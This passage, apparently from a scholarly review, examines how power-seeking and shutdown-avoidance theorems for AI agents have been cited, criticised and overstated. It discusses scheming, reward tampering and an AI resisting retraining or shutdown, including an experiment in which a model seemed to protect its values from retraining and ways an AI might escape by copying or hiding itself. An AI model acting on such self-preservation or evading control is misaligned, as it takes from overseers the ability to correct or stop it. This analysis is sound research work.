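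The result depends heavily on its assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list at the end of the paper. One is that rewards are never negative. If every state had a reward of −1, the agent would lose one point by shutting down and one point at every step by staying on, so it would shut down. Rearranging the rewards would not change this, because they are all the same.

Another condition is that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. The shutdown state must be new too. If developers include shutdown in training, its reward can no longer be swapped freely, and the proof fails. The proof also seems to need a condition that is not on the list. If an action the agent declined during training would have led to one of the unvisited states, giving that state a high reward could make the declined action the best one, and the new goal would then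 be incompatible with training. Separate levels of a game avoid this problem, because the agent can't cross from one to the other.

The assumption of a random goal is the hardest to accept, as CoinRun shows. By Krakovna and Kramar's definition, the compatible goals include "get the coin", "get to the end", "stand still whenever the coin has moved", and every other way of assigning rewards to unvisited states. The real agent carried on towards the end of the level, which was a natural extension of what it had learned. The proof doesn't need the draw to be exactly uniform, but the draw must treat the unvisited states alike, and a network that generalises from familiar states to similar ones doesn't do that. A reader of the paper objected on this ground that the results don't apply to trained networks such as large language models.

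*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on AI systems and human override, says that Krakovna and Kramar's result "moves the idealization" from optimality to compatibility with training, without removing it. If anything this is generous, because the result still assumes optimality as well. The agent has to behave optimally in the new situation according to whatever goal it has learned. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that results with substantial assumptions about goals or environments can give only limited support to instrumental convergence in Bostrom's sense, because Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of both.

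Still, this theorem comes closer than the others to the claim people want to make. An accurate citation might be: "Krakovna and Kramar proved that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation, if training gives it a random goal among those that fit its past behaviour and it pursues that goal optimally." In their title, they suitably claim only that power-seeking *can* be probable. Shortening this to "trained agents will avoid shutdown" presents the paper's assumptions about training as findings.

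### Ngo's objection to optimal policies

Richard Ngo, lead author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, raised a more basic objection in an online discussion with Turner, who was still defending the theorems as a model of future AI at the time.

Ngo first considered how an agent develops. He thought a highly intelligent planner with no goals would probably develop strong instrumental goals if trained on a random reward function, but a randomly initialised neural network trained on the same function would probably get stuck in some mediocre pattern of behaviour and never form anything like a goal. He thought people who reason about reward functions usually imagine the planner and forget about the network. Developers also choose the rewards while a system is becoming intelligent, so they might end up with one that never learns large-scale ambitions.

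Turner agreed that the path of training matters. Ngo then went further, saying it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He asked what the optimal policy would be for a human trying to maximize reproductive success. A person following that policy would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help predict what real people do.

Turner defended studying optimal behaviour as a simplified problem worth solving first. Researchers often use algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually. He admitted in a footnote, though, that the proofs he had in mind cover algorithms that keep a separate table entry for every state, which nobody uses for serious applications. Turner also said that anyone proposing a design that would be unsafe at the optimum but safe in practice should have "a strong story for why".

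Ngo replied that almost none of these theoretical guarantees hold for systems such as neural networks, which estimate values instead of storing them in a table. He added that in anything like the real world, an optimal policy would be impossibly complex and take infinite computing power to find. He compared an optimal policy in a table to a cheat sheet, which looks like skill only in very simple cases. He therefore thought optimal policies were a different phenomenon from trained ones, not a rough approximation to them. He said he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft but could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it well, wasn't going to take over the world.

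Turner also made a better argument than the one from convergence. He couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, he argued, if people can see that most goals are better served by avoiding shutdown, a superintelligent system can see it too. This argument requires only that the system be competent, which is a much weaker requirement than optimality. But it assumes that the system has a goal of the relevant kind and chooses its actions by their consequences. Ngo questioned that assumption, suggesting that neural networks might turn out to be very good at learning rules of conduct and very bad at planning towards outcomes. They could then do well on almost any reward function without acquiring instrumental goals.

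Turner later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been very right about optimal policies. He wrote that he had thought about the exchange several times since, and that not listening had been "a serious error" that made his work much less impactful. He still thought the theorems had interesting implications for the goals that a planner represents internally, but he no longer treated optimal policies for a training reward as a guide to what training produces.

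### Reward as a training signal

Turner explained his new view in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". He thought it was a mistake to conclude that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will have reward as its goal, at least for policy gradient methods, a common family of algorithms. The conclusion is natural because people often describe reinforcement learning as training an agent to maximise reward.

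In the simplest of these, a neural network with weights $w$ assigns a probability $\pi_w(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in state $s$. After the agent has acted and received a reward $r$, the algorithm changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall size of the change and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. The last factor is the direction in which the weights have to move to make action $a$ more likely. The reward determines how far they move, and whether they move towards the action or away from it. The network needn't receive the reward as an input or represent it anywhere.

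Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and steering the gripper towards it. If training has made the robot care about clearing rubbish, and it later finds out about the button, it has no particular reason to press the button itself. Doing so would gradually turn it into a robot that cares about pressing buttons, and it would stop clearing rubbish.

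Turner answered the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He argued that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets a reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training also selects for reaching red things. CoinRun has the same ambiguity. He also pointed out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and most people don't make that their main aim.

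The convergence theorems don't help either, because they require the agent to keep trying everything. Turner observed that such an algorithm would eventually lead him to cocaine, however far away it was, if cocaine were rewarding enough. People can decide never to try it. A robot that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself, so nobody will train a real robot that way.

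If Turner is right, the 2021 theorems don't describe what training on most reward functions would produce, though one can still apply them with the agent's learned goal in place of the reward function. It is then difficult to say which goals agents acquire, and Krakovna and Kramar try to do so with a random draw. Turner had not abandoned the informal thesis of instrumental convergence, since his argument about the rubbish robot relies on it. He thought the robot would avoid the button because, for most goals, an agent does better by not letting its goals change.

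The argument's scope is disputed. Turner later limited the essay's claim to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, and he accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need unlimited computing power, does maximise reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Programs that search ahead before each move, like the Go-playing AlphaGo, explicitly look for the moves with the best expected result.

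Turner also revised one of his supporting arguments in 2025. He had assumed that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for the algorithm to reinforce. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and he came to think that reinforcement learning might strengthen such thoughts. He still held that reward is not by definition an agent's goal and that whether it becomes one is an empirical question.

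### The notes of 2023 and the essay of 2024

In January 2023 Turner and his co-authors added a warning about learned policies to the 2021 paper. On 16 May he went much further in a note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal explanation of the theorems. He called the post beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He said it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of the role of reward functions, and he expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who hadn't absorbed his essay on reward.

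The note's criticism did not cover the follow-up paper, which Turner said had moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically. He had also told readers that the follow-up, unlike its predecessor, had a chance of applying to realistic agents. By 5 March 2024 he was criticising both papers. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems" because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. In a footnote he named both papers and joked that writing them had made him something of an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments".

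Those are the essay's only comments on the theorems. It mainly criticizes a different argument, about AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing their own. Some researchers call this scheming. According to the argument, training will probably produce a schemer because many more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than to behave well sincerely.

Turner answers this argument by quoting a parallel case from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Practically every function that gives the right answers to those 992 problems gives wrong answers almost everywhere else. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would be useless on new problems, but it learned to add. Knowing that most functions have some property therefore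 doesn't show that training will find one that has it.

In follow-up work, Krakovna and Kramar count the goals that fit an agent's training and find that most of them favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. Counting functions in the same way gives a badly wrong prediction in the addition example. Their conclusion could still be true, but it needs separate evidence that training picks at random among the goals that fit.

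*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* is narrower than its title. Turner argues that language models trained to predict text, and then lightly adjusted with human feedback, won't turn into schemers simply by getting bigger. He says he isn't arguing that alignment is easy or discussing systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents. He does worry, among other things, about people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects. When a commenter asked about very long reinforcement learning on varied tasks that rewards a system for achieving outcomes, Turner answered that this "could be a very bad idea", because training for agency might well produce agency, though it still wasn't obvious to him that it would lead to disaster by default.

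Turner never reported an error in the proofs of either paper, and the 2023 note affirms the technical claims, so a writer who cites the note as a refutation of the theorems misreports it. His opinion doesn't settle the theorems' relevance either, and his reasons carry the same weight they would coming from anyone else. But citing the theorems as a forecast about trained AI without mentioning that their lead author rejects this use leaves out something most readers would want to know.

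### Unsafe under ideal learning

Vanessa Kosoy, one of the two researchers who had caught Turner's unconditional claim in 2019, wrote the most forceful reply to the essay. In a review posted beneath it, she called the essay "deeply confused".

Turner had criticised Bostrom for writing that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise reward. Kosoy thought Bostrom meant specifically systems that keep learning as they operate and pursue long-term consequences. She said it made sense to focus on such systems because people would want those abilities in an AI that could defend them against other, dangerous AI. She acknowledged that language models adjusted with human feedback were at least superficially different, but said developers had already gone beyond them by applying reinforcement learning to models' step-by-step reasoning. She was not impressed that human feedback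 had worked well so far, because everyone expected it to work on systems too weak to fail catastrophically.

She then granted that deep learning often settles on a policy that doesn't maximise reward, but she did not find this reassuring. Developers design reinforcement learning algorithms with the aim of maximising reward. If a system would be unaligned even with perfect learning, she thought flaws in the learning were very unlikely to make it aligned while leaving it highly capable. She compared this to expecting a rocket to reach the moon *because of* errors in the equations for its orbit.

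Before he changed his mind, Turner had made almost the same argument to Ngo, asking for "a strong story for why" a design that was unsafe at the optimum would be safe in practice.

Kosoy also defended counting as a way to reason when one knows little. Deep learning generalises well, she argued, because researchers spent decades selecting methods that do. Someone who knew only that a method fitted the training data would be right to expect poor results on new data. Nobody has similarly selected methods that produce safe behaviour in highly capable systems. Deep learning seems to favour simple solutions, but as far as anyone can tell, simplicity doesn't strongly favour alignment. And when a network generalises badly, researchers add more data until it improves, which they couldn't do after a catastrophe.

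Her review suggests a use for the power-seeking theorems that survives Turner's criticism, though it doesn't mention them. The theorems describe what happens under ideal learning. If the optimal policy for some design would resist shutdown, its developers should be able to say why the trained policy won't. The theorems can't show that the optimal policy for a particular design would resist shutdown, because they count across many reward functions. A developer who has chosen one has to examine it directly, as Russell did with his coffee-fetching robot. The theorems also don't settle whether developers can give a good reason why the trained policy would behave differently. Ngo's suggestion that networks might learn rules of conduct more easily than long-range planning would be one, if experiments supported it.

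Another commenter gave Kosoy an example in which an agent's failure to pursue reward might prevent the harm from a flawed reward function. The agent could get the maximum reward by hacking into its own memory. It might never discover this by chance, and once it was clever enough to think of it, it might refuse, just as a person can refuse to try an addictive drug. The commenter claimed only that such cases deserve consideration and might be one part of a safety plan.

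Kosoy answered that the agent would just have exchanged one failure for another. A faulty navigation system doesn't make a rocket aimed at the moon likely to land on Mars. The case is even less reassuring for power-seeking, because the agent leaves its memory alone to protect its present goals, and protecting one's goals is on Bostrom's list of instrumental values. An agent that refuses to tamper with its reward for that reason could have the same reason to stop its developers from retraining it or switching it off.

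## Essays, advocacy and journalism, 2021 to 2026

Most people who come across the claim that AI will seek power get it from a news story, an essay or a web page rather than a conference paper. Some of these popular texts cite the theorems without their conditions, but many others don't mention the theorems at all.

### News coverage

Web searches for the paper's title, for Turner's name, and for "mathematically proven" together with "seek power" found no newspaper or magazine article that cites the theorems. The searches did not separately cover the archives of Vox, Scientific American or the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk), so they could have missed some. Still, journalists seem to cite the paper rarely. The one clear link between the theorems and the popular press is that Turner and colleagues cited Zador and LeCun's magazine article in their introduction.

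The closest match came from the trade press, in CoinGeek's *AI may soon resist shutdowns new study reveals AI power seeking trait*, which appears to cover a later study. CoinGeek presents the study as a discovery about AI in its headline, but a sentence it quotes from the study is hypothetical. The researchers reasoned that a system that did not resist shutdown would not hide its intentions while waiting to gain enough power to act on them.

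Other stories rely on a famous scientist. Landymore's *AI Godfather Warns That It’s Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* quotes Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the 2019 Facebook debate, as saying that the most advanced models "already show signs of self-preservation in experimental settings today". That is a claim about experiments on trained systems, so the test for citations doesn't apply to it. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, similarly presents the danger as an expert's warning. Reporters probably favor such stories because an experiment or a warning is an event they can cover, while a theorem about rearranged reward functions takes several paragraphs to explain and doesn't involve any AI doing anything.

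### Bengio's essay and the 80,000 Hours profile

Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) sets out his own argument in numbered definitions, hypotheses and claims, so it looks rather like a proof. He starts from the hypothesis that brains are biological machines, which would make human-level intelligence possible in a machine. He adds that a computer with human learning abilities would overtake people, because it could copy itself, pool its copies' experience and read the whole internet. He concludes that someone could build a superintelligent system with its own goals, and that this system could be catastrophically harmful unless its goals ensured that it avoided harming people.

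Every claim in the chain is about what *could* happen. Bengio points this out when he answers the objection that people may never build such a system, writing that his claim is "only that it could be built".

Bengio treats power as an intermediate goal. He argues that an entity that wants to achieve many of its goals will naturally come to want to understand and control its environment. He supports this with hypothetical examples, such as an AI that turns most of the planet into computing infrastructure to pursue a goal that people gave it. Like Hendrycks and Mazeika, he has in mind one entity with many goals, so the theorems would not have helped him much here. He also suggests that an AI that found a way to cheat and maximise its reward might then do anything to keep the reward coming. In his essay on reward, Turner disputes the underlying assumption that a trained system will want reward.

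A research text from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, cites the theorems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* includes the 2021 paper in a long list of sources for the statement that theoretical arguments "suggest" self-preservation and power-seeking are "near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimization". "Suggest" is suitably modest, but "near-universal" is far too strong for the theorems, in which "most" means at least half. The list also includes Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell, so a reader can't tell which source is meant to support "near-universal".

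80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. In its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi (2025) argue for these risks at length without citing the theorems. They argue that companies will build systems with long-term goals, because such systems would be very valuable, and that developers don't know how to reliably control which goals a system ends up with. They add that some intermediate goals help with a very wide range of long-term ones, just as a driver going to another city needs fuel whatever the reason for the trip. They conclude that advanced systems *may* seek power and try to disempower people who would otherwise stop them.

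Fenwick and Qureshi then concede that perhaps "most goals an AI could develop just won't lead to power-seeking". They do not reply with Turner's theorems, which seem relevant but count every rearrangement of a reward function equally, whereas the objection is about the goals that training might produce. Instead, they cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, seemed to act to protect its existing values from retraining. They take this as a sign that current models may already be developing some longer-term goals. They also point to the commercial demand for systems that could replace a chief executive, which would have to pursue a company's aims for months or years.

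In a footnote they mention another kind of counting argument, that AI systems will probably end up in conflict with humanity because more possible goals lead to conflict than don't. They call its plausibility contested and refer readers to Belrose and Pope's criticism. They also write that the danger doesn't depend on the system being a "completely unbounded ruthless optimiser", so they don't need to assume optimality either.

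Fenwick and Qureshi report various people's guesses about the size of the risk. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at anywhere from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares, a co-author of the earlier formal model). Fenwick and Qureshi think that even a 1% chance would be worth taking very seriously. This kind of argument only has to show that the chance isn't negligible, so a proof that AI will seek power would add little to it.

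The 2025 profile replaced a 2022 article. Introducing the profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, Zershaaneh Qureshi described the article's case for power-seeking as "mostly theoretical" and said the profile brings together recent experimental evidence.

### Texts that refer to the theorems

Five web texts besides the LawZero text refer to the theorems, and only one has a clear byline. Jason Crawford, who writes about technology and progress, posted it in 2023 as a preview of an essay for his site The Roots of Progress. *Longterm Wiki*, an online knowledge base on AI risk, has two related research reports, *Power-Seeking AI* and *Instrumental Convergence*. The other two texts are short explainers, *Power-Seeking* and *What are the power-seeking theorems?*.

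| Text | Date | What it cites | Key words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford's preview for The Roots of Progress | 2023 | The 2021 paper and a talk about it | "in any Markov model" | Loosened |
| *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* | 2025 or later | The 2021 paper, in a group | "near-universal consequences" | Loosened |
| *What are the power-seeking theorems?* | Undated | The theorems as a group | "incentivize reinforcement learning agents" | Loosened |
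| *Power-Seeking* | Undated | "Turner et al." | "statistical and structural, not universal" | Accurate |
| *Instrumental Convergence* | Undated | The 2021 paper | "mathematical validation" | Overstated |
| *Power-Seeking AI* | October 2025 or later | The 2021 paper and both follow-ups | "mathematical inevitability" | Overstated |

### From the paper to Crawford's essay

Crawford explains in his preview how he found the 2021 paper. He wanted to know whether anything beyond thought experiments supported the belief that AI would seek power, so he looked up what Ngo, Chan and Mindermann had cited in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. He found two references. One was an Anthropic paper in which researchers asked language models multiple-choice questions, such as whether they would object to having their goals changed. The other was the 2021 paper, which he also found in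 LessWrong's wiki entry on instrumental convergence.

The table tracks three of the theorems' conditions along this route. Ngo and his co-authors revised their sentence several times, and the table uses the preprint wording that Crawford most likely saw.

| Text | Whose behaviour | Which goals | Which environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract by Turner and colleagues | Optimal policies | "Most reward functions" | Those with certain symmetries |
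| Ngo and colleagues' preprint | "Optimal policies" | Only "statistically" | No condition |
| Crawford's summary | Whoever is trying to "optimize" | A "random reward function" | "Any Markov model" |

The condition on the environment disappeared at the first step. Crawford went back to the paper and quoted its phrase about "certain graphical symmetries present in many MDPs", but he left the condition out of his next sentence. There he wrote that all the paper actually shows is that "in any Markov model", heading towards a larger part of the state space makes you more likely to optimise a random reward function. That isn't true in general, and the paper's appendix contains a counterexample.

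Crawford, a sceptic, mistakenly took the theorem to hold in every Markov model. This helps to explain why he was unimpressed by the paper, which he thought added little to the intuition that "it's better to have options". A result that held in every such model would be close to a truism. The theorem is interesting because the result holds in some environments and fails in others, and the symmetries are enough to guarantee it.

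Crawford also didn't mention that the result covers only optimal policies, although this would have strengthened his main argument. He thought that an innocuous goal would lead to dangerous power-seeking only under extreme optimisation pressure. His examples were Bostrom's machine that keeps checking whether it has made 32 paperclips, and a robot from Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, whose only goal is to hold down a button. For every plan that keeps the button pressed with probability 0.999, there is another that achieves 0.9999 by using up the energy of another star. Crawford replied that nobody has an economic reason to build such a machine. He argued that the systems people will pay for have to understand return on investment, and that using up a star for such a small gain in probability would be a very poor return.

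An optimal policy is under this kind of pressure because it takes any improvement, however small, unless the reward function includes a penalty for doing so. So Crawford's objection to the button robot is in effect an objection to using optimal policies as a model of real machines. Ngo had also made this objection.

A commenter on the preview focused on this argument and treated the earlier sections, including the one about the theorem, as background. The commenter compared a machine rewarded purely for outcomes to a student who checks their exam answers a sixth time because there is still time left. In the commenter's view, such a machine would stop checking only if its designers attached a cost to checking. The commenter agreed that they could do this, but said the machine might find a way around the costs, for example by making enough money to cover them. Neither side's argument depended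 on what Turner had proved.

Crawford concluded that there was no strong theoretical or empirical basis for expecting power-seeking, and called it "no more than a thought experiment". Later experiments have made the empirical part of his conclusion out of date. In 2023 he could cite few tests. In one of them, evaluators had found early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 ineffective at acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

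### The Longterm Wiki pages

The *Longterm Wiki* reports make the opposite mistake to Crawford, who thought the theorem showed very little. They treat it as proof that AI will seek power.

According to *Instrumental Convergence*, Turner's proof demonstrated that optimal policies statistically tend towards power-seeking "in most environments". Turner and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the symmetries exist in *many* environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed, and that *most reward functions* favour power in those environments. *Instrumental Convergence* applies "most" to environments instead of reward functions. This matters because the theorems give a precise way to count reward functions, by rearranging them, but no way to count environments.

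On its own, that sentence would only be loosened, since it keeps "optimal policies". But the report then calls the proof a "mathematical validation" of instrumental convergence, which it defines as a tendency of *intelligent agents* to develop similar subgoals. A theorem about the best possible behaviour can't validate a claim about the goals that agents develop, so the passage as a whole is slightly overstated. The report also says Omohundro and Bostrom "formalized" the thesis, though both argued for it informally.

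*Power-Seeking AI* is a clearer case. Its background section describes the 2021 paper as having turned power-seeking "from philosophical concern to formal theorem". It then gives "yes, for most reward functions and environment structures" as Turner's answer to whether advanced AI systems have an incentive to seek resources and power. The theorems are about optimal policies, though the 2021 paper's abstract does open with a dispute about intelligent agents. A later table of causes states that the theorems "prove mathematical inevitability for most reward functions" and lists the confidence as "Very High". Something that holds for most reward functions isn't inevitable, and even in the 2021 paper's eight-state example, shutting down is the best choice under some reward functions.

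Several smaller changes in the report all make the theorems sound more applicable.

- Power becomes "the ability to reach diverse future states", which is closer to the older measure, empowerment, than to POWER.
- In the abstract, many environments with a shutdown option *have* the symmetries. In the table of causes, environments where shutdown is possible *create* incentives to seek power, so a condition that someone would have to check has turned into a cause.
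- The report attributes to Turner's 2022 paper a result about agents that are uncertain about their own reward function. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't require any uncertainty in the agent.
- From Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, the report infers that "even non-optimal trained systems likely exhibit power-seeking". In their proof, the agent acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned.

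The report also places Turner at UC Berkeley, though the 2021 paper lists him at Oregon State University. The error doesn't affect the argument, but it suggests that nobody checked the summary against the paper's first page.

*Power-Seeking AI* does note that Turner has warned against over-interpreting the results for practical forecasting, because optimal policies differ from the ones that training produces. But it immediately adds that experiments in 2024 and 2025 have dramatically narrowed this gap, so the warning reads like a problem that researchers have mostly solved. Elsewhere it describes instrumental convergence as a prediction about what "might plausibly happen", which is hard to reconcile with inevitability.

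The report's summary table has a similar conflict. In one row, the cause of power-seeking is the "fundamental mathematics of optimization, not implementation flaws". Another row contrasts models that resisted shutdown in tests with models that never did, with the suggestion that the training method may matter more than capability. If it does, power-seeking depends partly on how a system is built, and the mathematics of optimisation can't be the whole explanation.

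A third page, Longterm Wiki's *Power-Seeking Emergence Conditions Model*, gives an estimated "60-90% probability of power-seeking in sufficiently capable optimizers", with the behaviour emerging at 50–70% of optimal task performance. The page is tagged "formal-analysis" and "optimal-policies", but neither range could come from the theorems. They give no probability that a real system will have a particular goal, so any such figure has to be someone's judgement.

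It also isn't possible to set a general threshold for how well an agent can perform before it has to start keeping its options open. Even in the five-state candy game, that threshold depends heavily on how much the agent values the future.

The *Longterm Wiki* pages belong to related projects, but none of this establishes that one copied another, since each may have drawn on the paper or on other summaries of it. Unlike Crawford's preview, the pages don't show how the claim reached them, so one can only compare their wording with the abstract's.

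### Two short explainers

The explainer *Power-Seeking* covers the theorems in fewer than 200 words and keeps nearly everything that matters, so lack of space doesn't explain why the conditions are missing elsewhere. It describes the symmetries as, roughly, one set of reachable end states being a larger copy of another. It limits the claim to most reward functions and to optimal policies, and repeats the warning from the paper's arXiv page that optimal policies "can be qualitatively divorced" from those that training produces. It also says that the work is "not a proof that any given trained system will exhibit" power-seeking.

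The explainer has two minor flaws. It describes "most" as a measure over a distribution of rewards, when it is a count within each orbit, and it doesn't mention that the shutdown result is restricted to average reward. A bigger problem is the page's opening prediction that sufficiently capable optimizers will tend to seek power, whatever goal people gave them. That prediction doesn't cite the theorems, so it doesn't change the verdict, but anyone who reads only the opening will see Omohundro's prediction without Turner's conditions.

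*What are the power-seeking theorems?* is written for beginners and is accurate about what the theorems don't establish. It says that the theorems "do not prove our certain doom" and rely on many simplifying assumptions. Its definition of power is also close to the one in the 2021 paper.

The explainer uses the word "optimal" in that definition but omits it when stating the result, saying that most reward functions give *reinforcement learning agents* an incentive to seek power and avoid death. Those agents are trained, and the 2021 theorems don't cover trained agents. The explainer also says the theorems show that this behaviour will become more probable as agents become more advanced. The closest claim in the literature is from Turner and Tadepalli, who suggest, but don't prove, that better training algorithms are easier to redirect.

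The explainer's other caveat, that the theorems apply only to reinforcement learning agents, is also wrong. Whether a policy is optimal doesn't depend on how it was produced, and the 2022 theorem covers procedures that don't learn at all. A reader who relied on this caveat would judge whether the theorems apply to an AI system by checking whether engineers trained it with reinforcement learning. It is more useful to check how close the system's behaviour comes to the best possible for some goal.

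## How philosophers have cited and tested the theorems, 2023 to 2026

The power-seeking theorems compare actions across many possible goals, while the claim that AI will disempower people is about what particular machines will do. Even an accurate account of the theorems therefore falls far short of establishing that claim. Since 2023 several philosophers have tried to spell out the premises that would connect the two.

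### How much power, and what kind

Thorstad has examined the connection in the most detail. He starts from Carlsmith's six-step argument, which claims that (1) by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents, (2) they will have strong incentives to do so, (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use, (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over people, (5) this will grow until all humanity is disempowered, and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe.

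Instrumental convergence is supposed to support the steps about alignment and power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument. Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom joined with "implying that": Goal Realization (power would help with many goals) and Goal Pursuit (many intelligent agents would probably pursue it). He then adds Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (many intelligent agents would probably pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future). Carlsmith's argument needs this last claim. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

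Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates Bostrom's two claims in much the same way. For example, Gallow might benefit from being a billionaire but won't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. According to Gallow, people who write that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power often slide from claiming that power would be useful to claiming that it would be rational to pursue it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that such arguments also need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

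The 2021 theorems partly avoid Gallow's objection. If an action is optimal for some reward function, it is the best choice even after counting every drawback included in that function. The results about POWER alone don't avoid the objection, because seeking POWER can be a detour, as it is on the road map in the paper's appendix. None of the theorems measures how far an agent would go, so they don't distinguish between a robot that avoids its off switch by staying in the next room and one that conquers a continent to protect the switch.

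An agent could also want power but want other things more. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which seek power but don't wipe out every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people in other countries.

The word "power" itself needs attention. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish three meanings:

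- *Resource control* is command over things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions.
- *Goal robustness* is being well placed to achieve one particular goal whatever happens, like a chess player who controls the centre of the board.
- *Goal-agnostic power* is being well placed for a wide variety of goals, from the point of view of an observer who doesn't know which goal the agent has.

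POWER measures goal-agnostic power, but people would lose out if an AI gained resource control. Gaining one doesn't always mean gaining the other. The President of the United States controls enormous resources, for example, but the job would make it hard to play professional baseball. Levinstein and Rushing expect an advanced AI with goals to seek goal robustness, but they think it unreasonable to be very confident either way about resource control. They personally put the chance that such a system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%.

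### Premise shifting

Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues argue for the wrong premise. He thinks their results most naturally support what he calls Shutdown Avoidance, the claim that an agent already pursuing goals that would disempower humanity if achieved will probably resist being switched off. This would answer someone who thinks people could simply unplug a dangerous machine, but it doesn't explain why the machine would be pursuing such goals in the first place.

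Thorstad considers two ways of getting from the theorems to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can, partly to stop people from limiting them. But Gallow points out that a future without humans might offer an agent fewer choices, because other thinking beings keep forcing decisions on it. The second is that agents will seek POWER itself. But an agent can seek POWER to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales, so he thinks we can't tell whether this is dangerous until we know what the agent wants.

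This criticism is correct about people who cite the theorems as a complete argument for catastrophe, but it is less damaging to the paper. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers others, and wrote that they "make no claims" about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible. They described understanding the risks as "the first step" in addressing them.

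A defender can also argue that Shutdown Avoidance belongs earlier in the argument than Thorstad puts it. If people can switch off an AI that has a harmless goal, and being off would prevent it from achieving that goal, then it has a reason to take that ability away from them, even if it had no conflict with them before. Thorstad grants that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for preventing shutdown. Disempowerment often won't be necessary, as Zador had already told Russell in 2019. An AI might copy itself elsewhere, hide, or make itself too useful to switch off.

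Whether one agent's power comes at the expense of another's depends on what the agents want. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza. They all like the same toppings, and each is so meek that they would accept anything another friend suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, each could get what they wanted only if the others couldn't prevent it. Tarsney leaves it to future work to establish formally when an agent that seeks power would also seek to disempower others. To conclude from the theorems that an AI would disempower us, one must therefore also assume, at least, that its aims conflict with ours and that it has no easier way to achieve them than overpowering us.

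### Dreamland

Thorstad also asks whether a simple technical fix would remove the threat. He replaces the shutdown state in the eight-state environment with a network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep.

Suppose the agent can also stay in any dream state indefinitely, each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, and the agent maximises average reward. The table shows how often each opening move is optimal, in rounded percentages.

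| Dream states | Enter Dreamland | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original shutdown state) | 24% | 29% | 47% |
| 2 | 38% | 23% | 38% |
| 3 | 49% | 19% | 32% |
| 10 | 76% | 8% | 15% |
| 100 | 97% | 1% | 2% |

Dreamland gains because the agent will settle in whichever dream state has the highest reward, and the best of a hundred draws is usually very good. The count over rearrangements changes in the same way. If every state has a different reward, and there are ten dream states and two rooms on the right, C and D, then the highest of those twelve rewards is in Dreamland in ten-twelfths of the arrangements. Dreamland is therefore the better choice five times as often as going right.

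Three dream states are enough for the theorems to support entering Dreamland at every discount rate. If the right hall is swapped with the dream state where the agent arrives, and C and D are swapped with the other two, anything the agent could do on the right has an exact equivalent in Dreamland, with the same timing, so Proposition 6.9 applies. A similar swap works for the left. The result about avoiding shutdown requires average reward, so the theorems support entering Dreamland under weaker conditions.

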